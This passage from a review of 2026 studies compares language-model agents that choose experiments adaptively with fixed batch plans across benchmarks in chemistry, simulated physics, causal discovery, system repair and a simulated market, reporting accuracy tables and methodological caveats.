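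In one arm, Claude reads a report on the predictor's errors in every round and can change the settings each time. In the other, it reads the report only once, after the first 96 measurements, and its settings then stay fixed. Both arms retrain the predictor after every round, so even a fixed rule such as "choose the highest predicted values" can select different variants in response to new data. The comparison therefore measures the value of revising the procedure rather than the difference between an adaptive policy and a batch plan.

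Zeng and Luo found no clear benefit from repeated consultation. They used two scores, averaged over the last four rounds. One is a transformed correlation between the predicted and true rankings of unseen variants. The other, recovery, is the number of the best unseen variants in the predictor's top 96, divided by the maximum possible number.

| Score | Consulted every round | Consulted once | 95% interval for the difference |
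|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.590 | 0.600 | −0.028 to 0.007 |
| Recovery | 0.391 | 0.390 | −0.012 to 0.013 |

The amount of detail in the report made little difference either. When Claude received a single performance score instead of the full report, the average ranking score changed by 0.0006.

With 672 random measurements, a search over 120 combinations of settings raised the ranking score by an average of 0.072 over the default settings. This result does not show that the best settings change during a search. If the same settings remain good throughout, one consultation is enough, and even an ideal controller would gain little from further reports.

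Another comparison is closer to adaptive versus batch selection. With default settings, Zeng and Luo selected variants either at random or with a rule that favours high or uncertain predictions. The random selection does not depend on earlier outcomes, so it could have been fixed in advance. Using outcomes raised recovery from 0.349 to 0.383 but lowered the ranking score from 0.603 to 0.589. Concentrating on promising variants helps find the best ones, but random measurements may represent the whole range better.

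When Claude controlled only the selection rule, recovery was 0.377, no better than with the fixed adaptive rule. The predictor could already use the outcomes. Random selection is not the best possible batch plan, so the 0.034 difference in recovery may overstate what adapting adds.

### Responding to results with little prior knowledge

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (*Prior Knowledge or Search?*, 2026) reduced the role of prior knowledge by asking language models to find the lowest point of an unknown mathematical function. The prompt contained only the limits of the search and the values at the points tested so far. In one test, the researchers supplied ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closer to the best point so far than to the most recent one. The models were therefore responding to the values, but they searched mainly around the best point so far.

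This strategy worked better on some functions than on others. Redko and colleagues compared three language models with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that adjusts where and how widely it searches as results arrive. With 50 tests each, the language models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 of 100 functions with many low points. They beat it on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems and 13 of 48 standard problems with five variables. In the physical problems, good solutions were isolated, so a search that stayed near an early success could easily miss them.

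In the same study, agents wrote programs meant to run fast on graphics processors. One agent wrote up to five versions in sequence and received a report on errors and speed after each. Another wrote five versions independently, saw all five reports together and then wrote a sixth. The sequential agent generally improved more programs over its first attempt than the other agent did. The exception was standard problem sizes in CUDA, a common programming language for graphics processors, where the difference was small.

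This suggests that seeing results several times can help more than seeing them once, but the agents also differed in other ways. The sequential agent could correct one problem at a time, while the other had to read five programs and reports in a long prompt. Testing an agent that wrote five versions in sequence without reports would help separate the benefit of seeing results from the benefit of repeated revision.

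Repeated revision did not always improve the programs. Redko and colleagues also used TVM IR, a less common language for describing the same kinds of computation. On the harder problems with small inputs, gpt-oss-120b's share of correct programs rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA between the first and fifth versions, but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR.

Redko and colleagues think that the models knew too little about TVM IR to make good use of the reports. But the tasks also differed in their starting points. The agent began with a working program in TVM IR, whereas for CUDA it had to translate one from another language. Once a version worked, the agent also had to try to make it faster, which could break the program. An agent that saved its best version could return to it whenever a revision failed, so a worse latest version need not mean a worse final answer.

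## How do agents in simulated worlds compare with designs that ignore results?

The catalyst benchmark of Kuroki and colleagues compares ten language models with a fixed plan that ignores results. The models and the plan all worked on the same 200 reactions, with five runs per reaction. They also used the same fitting program, so any real difference in accuracy comes from the choice of runs.

### A fixed plan, an optimizer and a simulator

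The fixed plan spreads its five runs widely without using chemical knowledge or experimental results. For each reaction, a program divides the allowed range of each starting concentration into five slices, equal on a logarithmic scale, and places one run in each slice, a design called a Latin hypercube. The program generates 128 such plans and keeps the one whose two closest runs are furthest apart.

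Kuroki and colleagues also ran an adaptive method that knows no chemistry, called Bayesian optimization. After each run, it records the entropy over the 20 mechanisms. It makes its first two runs at widely spaced settings. For each later run, a statistical model predicts the entropy μ(x) at 512 randomly chosen settings x, along with the uncertainty σ(x) of each prediction, and the method picks the setting with the lowest value of

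μ(x) − σ(x)

It therefore favours settings where it expects low entropy or where it knows little.

The simulation-based reference described earlier also adapts. It starts with one run from a widely spaced plan, then compares 100 possible settings before each later run.

### Which models beat the fixed plan

The table shows how often the fitting program selected the true mechanism after five runs. A random guess would be right 5% of the time.

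| Who or what chose the runs | Correct mechanism |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% |
| Fixed plan | 46.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 42.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

The tenth model, Mistral Large 3, scored about as well as Bayesian optimization. The simulation-based reference scored higher than every language model.

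With 200 reactions, the margin of error for a difference between two of these scores is about 10 points if the scores are independent. The two Gemini models lead the fixed plan by more than that, at 14.5 and 11 points, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads it by only 5.5. Every method was tested on the same reactions, so a paired comparison could be more precise. But even if Opus and the fixed plan had different outcomes in only 20% of reactions, the margin would still be about 6 points.

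Bayesian optimization scored 4 points below the fixed plan, also within the margin of error, so adapting without any knowledge of the mechanisms brought no visible benefit. One likely reason is that the method gets only a single number from each run, which doesn't show which mechanisms are still plausible. That number also depends on all the runs so far, so a setting can score well just because the method tried it late, after earlier runs had removed most of the uncertainty. The method then favors similar settings, where another run may add little. Also, with a budget of five runs, only three of its choices can draw on earlier results.

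Part of the remaining error may be unrelated to the choice of runs. Twelve of the 20 mechanisms differ only in how the catalyst stops working, and the fitting program picks the mechanism that fits best, with no penalty for extra rate constants. A mechanism with more constants can fit the noise more closely than the true mechanism does, however good the experiments are.

### What a lead over a generic plan can mean

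Gemini 3.1 Pro had two advantages over the fixed plan. It saw results before choosing its next run, and it knew some chemistry. Its lead combines the two:

lead over the generic plan = (sequential score − score of its own batch plan) + (score of its own batch plan − generic plan's score)

The first bracket is the model's adaptivity gain. The second is the value of its knowledge and planning, which it could use without seeing any results. The benchmark provides only their sum, so a lead of 14.5 points could come entirely from adapting or entirely from planning. The model could even have a batch plan 20 points better than the generic one and lose 5.5 points by adapting badly.

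The search for an object among 16 positions shows how much prior knowledge can contribute. Suppose the task description says that the object is in one of the first five positions 80% of the time, each equally likely. A generic plan with four evenly spaced "above x?" questions lets the investigator name the right position 37% of the time. An informed batch plan uses the questions "above 1?", "above 2?", "above 3?" and "above 4?", which raises this to 80%. An adaptive investigator who halves the candidates with each question always finds the object. This is 63 percentage points better than the generic plan, but only 20 of those points come from adapting, and the other 43 come from prior knowledge.

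A chemist could also write an informed plan for the catalyst problem before seeing any results. In some of the candidate mechanisms, two catalyst molecules combine, so the plan should include both a low and a high amount of catalyst. In others, the product disables the catalyst, so one run should start with product present. A run with little substrate would test the mechanisms that need a second substrate molecule.

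Gemini 3.1 Pro's settings are consistent with either explanation. About 26% of its runs were near a corner of the allowed range, with both substrate and catalyst close to their minimum or maximum. The simulation-based reference put 25% of its runs there, and about 9% of randomly placed runs would fall there. Extreme settings may be more informative in this world, in which case a fixed plan with more of them would also beat the generic one. Kuroki and colleagues did not test such a plan, and they caution that these measures do not show that a model chose its runs to test particular hypotheses.

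Another of their tests makes the planning explanation more plausible for this model. The model saw only the labels M1 to M20 and a number for how well each mechanism fitted, without the mechanisms' definitions. Learning that M7 fits slightly better than M6 then gives no hint about which concentrations would separate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 60.5%, almost the same as before, so much of its lead may come from general knowledge of which settings make reactions informative. It might also have responded to the overall pattern of the fits, or recognized the candidates, which come from a published list.

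Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 44.0% in the same test, slightly below that of the fixed plan. The model evidently needed the definitions, but the drop does not show that it needed the results, because the definitions would help just as much in writing a batch plan.

The same problem affects the models that only matched the fixed plan. GPT-5.4 might have gained from its results but started from poor ideas about which runs to make, or it might have started well and then reacted badly. Comparing it with its own committed plan would distinguish these cases, because both arms would draw on the same knowledge.

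### Do the models' written reasons show that they adapt?

Kuroki and colleagues also scored the reasoning that the models wrote before their second, third and fourth runs. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged 120 pieces of reasoning from each of the ten models, but neither judged its own. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four steps:

- updating beliefs: naming the mechanisms that currently fit best
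- discriminating between hypotheses: explaining how those mechanisms differ
- designing the experiment: choosing a run that tests the difference
- predicting: stating what each mechanism would produce in that run

Nearly all the models updated their beliefs well, which here required little more than reading a list of 20 numbers. They differed much more in experiment design and prediction. Across the ten models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with experiment design (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00) and 0.74 with prediction (0.22 to 0.96).

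Mistral Large 3, for example, interpreted its results correctly but designed a run poorly suited to the remaining question. It concluded that the catalyst probably needed activating and that the two leading mechanisms differed in whether activation was reversible. It then proposed adding product to see whether the system would "reset", although product plays no direct part in the activation step.

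Two researchers with chemistry expertise checked 60 of the scored pieces. Their average scores for each model correlated with the judges' at 0.86 and 0.92 for prediction, and at 0.82 and 0.58 for experiment design. The interval for the 0.58 correlation included zero. The two experts also agreed less with each other on design (0.60) than on prediction (0.94). The scores for design, the step most closely related to accuracy, are therefore less reliable than those for prediction.

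A model that explains its experiment better does not necessarily choose a better experiment. The judges saw what a model wrote but not how informative its run was. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to carry out all four steps explicitly, the prediction scores rose for every model. But the changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Each interval extended about 8 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

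These scores are only indirect evidence that a model adapts. The model's reason for making a low-substrate run after the second result may have been just as sensible before the first result, and the run might already have been in the model's batch plan.

### Random experiments in unfamiliar physics

Knowledge of real chemistry or physics is less useful in a world with invented laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds, some with hidden particles or forces that change over time. In each round, an agent submits a list of test particles with their starting positions, speeds and charges, and the simulator returns their noisy paths. At the end, the agent must explain the law in words and write a program that predicts new paths. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% of the variance of the paths and a language-model judge rates the explanation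 at least 0.9 out of 1.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Within five attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50.0% of the worlds and GPT-5.5 passed 36.4%.

An optional mode chooses the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still sees every result and revises its theory, but it can no longer choose experiments or adapt those choices to the results. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with their own experiments than with random ones, and the difference was larger for Opus. Open-weight models did about equally well either way.

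An agent's advantage over random experiments may come from good planning alone. In the study of economic preferences by Hedman and colleagues, an optimized batch plan yielded more than three times as much information as random questions, with no feedback in either case. An agent can also plan sensibly before seeing any results, for example by placing particles at both short and long distances. Wiemann and colleagues describe an agent that failed to notice a force changing over time because it measured at too few times. A batch plan with more measurement times could have avoided this failure.

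Wiemann and colleagues also varied the number of rounds from 2 to 16. Opus 4.7 improved steadily with more rounds. GPT-5.5 started ahead, but its pass rate and explanations stopped improving after four rounds, although its predictions kept getting more accurate. They suspect that it settles on a law early and then only adjusts the numbers in it. Extra rounds let an agent collect more data and respond to results more often, so Opus's improvement could come from either. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to keep the total number of particles fixed while varying the number of rounds.

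*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a more specific control, in which a language model predicts the outcomes of new experiments from existing data, and either the model or a separate algorithm chooses which data to collect. Because the same model makes the predictions, the difference in error depends on the quality of the chosen experiments. However, both methods can respond to results, so this control compares two adaptive policies.

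### Evidence collected to a fixed plan

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave an agent data collected according to somebody else's plan. The task is to find which variables directly cause an outcome Y. The variable names are random strings, so an agent cannot guess the answer from their meaning. The agent has a limited budget for observations and experiments.

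An experiment must be well controlled to identify a direct cause. Suppose X affects Z and Z affects Y. Changing X then changes Y, so a simple experiment makes X look like a direct cause. But if the investigator holds Z fixed while changing X, Y stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one set of observations and one experiment for each candidate variable. It found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 worlds when the experiments held all the other candidates fixed, and in 9 of the same 15 when they let the other candidates vary. The model could request more data in both versions, but it often did not make up for the less informative experiments. Fifteen worlds are too few to be sure of the difference. Even if holding the other candidates fixed gave the better result in every world where the outcomes differed, an exact paired test would give p = 0.06.

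With the package, the agent no longer needs to choose experiments, though it still can. The package is useful here mainly because it shows that a list fixed in advance, with one controlled experiment per candidate, provides nearly everything the agent needs. This conclusion is supported by a statistical procedure in the same study, which runs one controlled experiment on every candidate, regardless of its initial observations, and then applies a standard test. At the benchmark's default budget, the procedure found the exact answer in 299 of 300 trials.

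Adapting can therefore add almost nothing to the chance of an exact answer at that budget. An agent that fails there did not carry out a plan it could have written at the start. With a fifth of the budget, the same procedure succeeded in only 60 of 300 trials. Adapting could help more with this smaller budget, because an agent could use early observations to discard unlikely candidates and spend its remaining experiments on the others.

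Most of the agents' mistakes were planning failures. Liu and colleagues traced 94.5% of the errors they could attribute to missing or inadequate evidence rather than to misreading good evidence. In worlds without indirect effects, the most common problem was that the agent never ran an experiment on a candidate, including cases where it judged the candidate from observations alone. In worlds with indirect effects, 44% of the errors came from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed.

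Agents performed considerably better after changes that did not require them to use results better. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised the share of exact answers from 21% to 64%, mainly by preventing it from spending its budget on a few large purchases. When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per world. They then found the exact answer in 87%, 73% and 40% of worlds, while GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure.

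A batch arm might even help such agents, because having to list all the experiments in advance could remind them to include every candidate. An agent choosing one experiment at a time may stop before it has tested them all. Liu and colleagues did not test this. But an agent that does not know how to control an experiment would make the same mistake in either arm.

### A simple script that uses results

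Chen and colleagues compared agents with a script that makes limited use of results. In their failing production systems, the script measures everything once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output, and tests them. It found a working repair in just over half of 54 worlds. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, repaired 53%, while choosing controls and settings at random repaired 13%. Using results in a fixed, simple way was about as successful as the agent's free choice, though the script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory.

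With only its notes and code to rely on, GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and correctly explained the fault in 41% of worlds. Showing it the full history, including earlier results, raised that share to 56% (p = 0.02). Qwen3.8-27B improved from 4% to 19%, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not change. The agents also had the history when they wrote their final answers, so better experiments may account for only part of the improvement.

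GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in 89% of worlds, but it ran a working repair in only 50%. The GPT-6 models' answers most often failed because they left out a second control or used the wrong setting. An early result can show whether a setting should be higher or lower, so finding the right setting is a natural place to look for an adaptivity gain.

### Removing experiments altogether

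When an agent sees experimental results matters little if it cannot benefit from experiments at all. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models benefit by giving the same models either observations alone or observations plus a few experiments. The task was to draw an arrow from each cause to its effect among four to seven variables. The score combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A program that drew arrows at random scored 23.6%.

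| Method | Observations only | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with statistical tools | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The algorithm leaves a link without a direction when observations cannot determine one, which is why it scores so low without experiments. It then chooses each experiment to find the directions that are still missing. Its score improved with experiments, so they contained useful information, but the models working from raw data gained nothing from them. With statistical tools, both models did better when they could experiment, but neither exceeded Sonnet's score from raw observations, partly because the tools made the models less likely to assign a direction.

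An adaptive-versus-batch ablation would probably find no difference for these models without tools, because they cannot use experimental data, not because they lack useful feedback.

In the simulated market of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, access to experiments reduced the losses of GPT-5.6 Luna. In a placebo condition, the agent could request experiments but always received the same report from a different market. One trader's mix of strategies changed over time in the market where the agent's decision took effect and in one of the two real laboratories, but not in the other.

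| Information for GPT-5.6 Luna | Average loss relative to the better measure | Better measure chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 8.878 | 30 of 48 |
| Placebo reports | 6.509 | 33 of 48 |
| Laboratory with a changing mix | 3.785 | 37 of 48 |
| Laboratory with a fixed mix | 2.660 | 44 of 48 |

The placebo, a report from another market, accounted for 2.4 of the 5.1 units that Luna gained from the laboratory with a changing mix, possibly because it showed what a crash looks like. The remaining 2.7 units are the better estimate of what evidence about the right market added, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 6.3. In an earlier exploratory study by the same group, which had no placebo condition, access to this laboratory reduced the average losses of all four models by 41% to 88%.

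This benchmark, which measures the value of having experiments, cannot measure what an agent gains by choosing them in response to earlier results. The agent may make eight requests, but the menu has only three experiments, one of which compares the market with itself, and repeating an experiment adds no information. A batch plan that requests each experiment once therefore collects all the available information, and an adaptive policy cannot collect more. Lu and colleagues propose a strong fixed schedule of experiments as the next comparison. Adapting could help in that comparison only if the menu offered more useful experiments than the agent may request.

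None of these comparisons, from the catalyst reactions to the simulated market, includes a test in which the same agent must commit to all its experiments before seeing any results.
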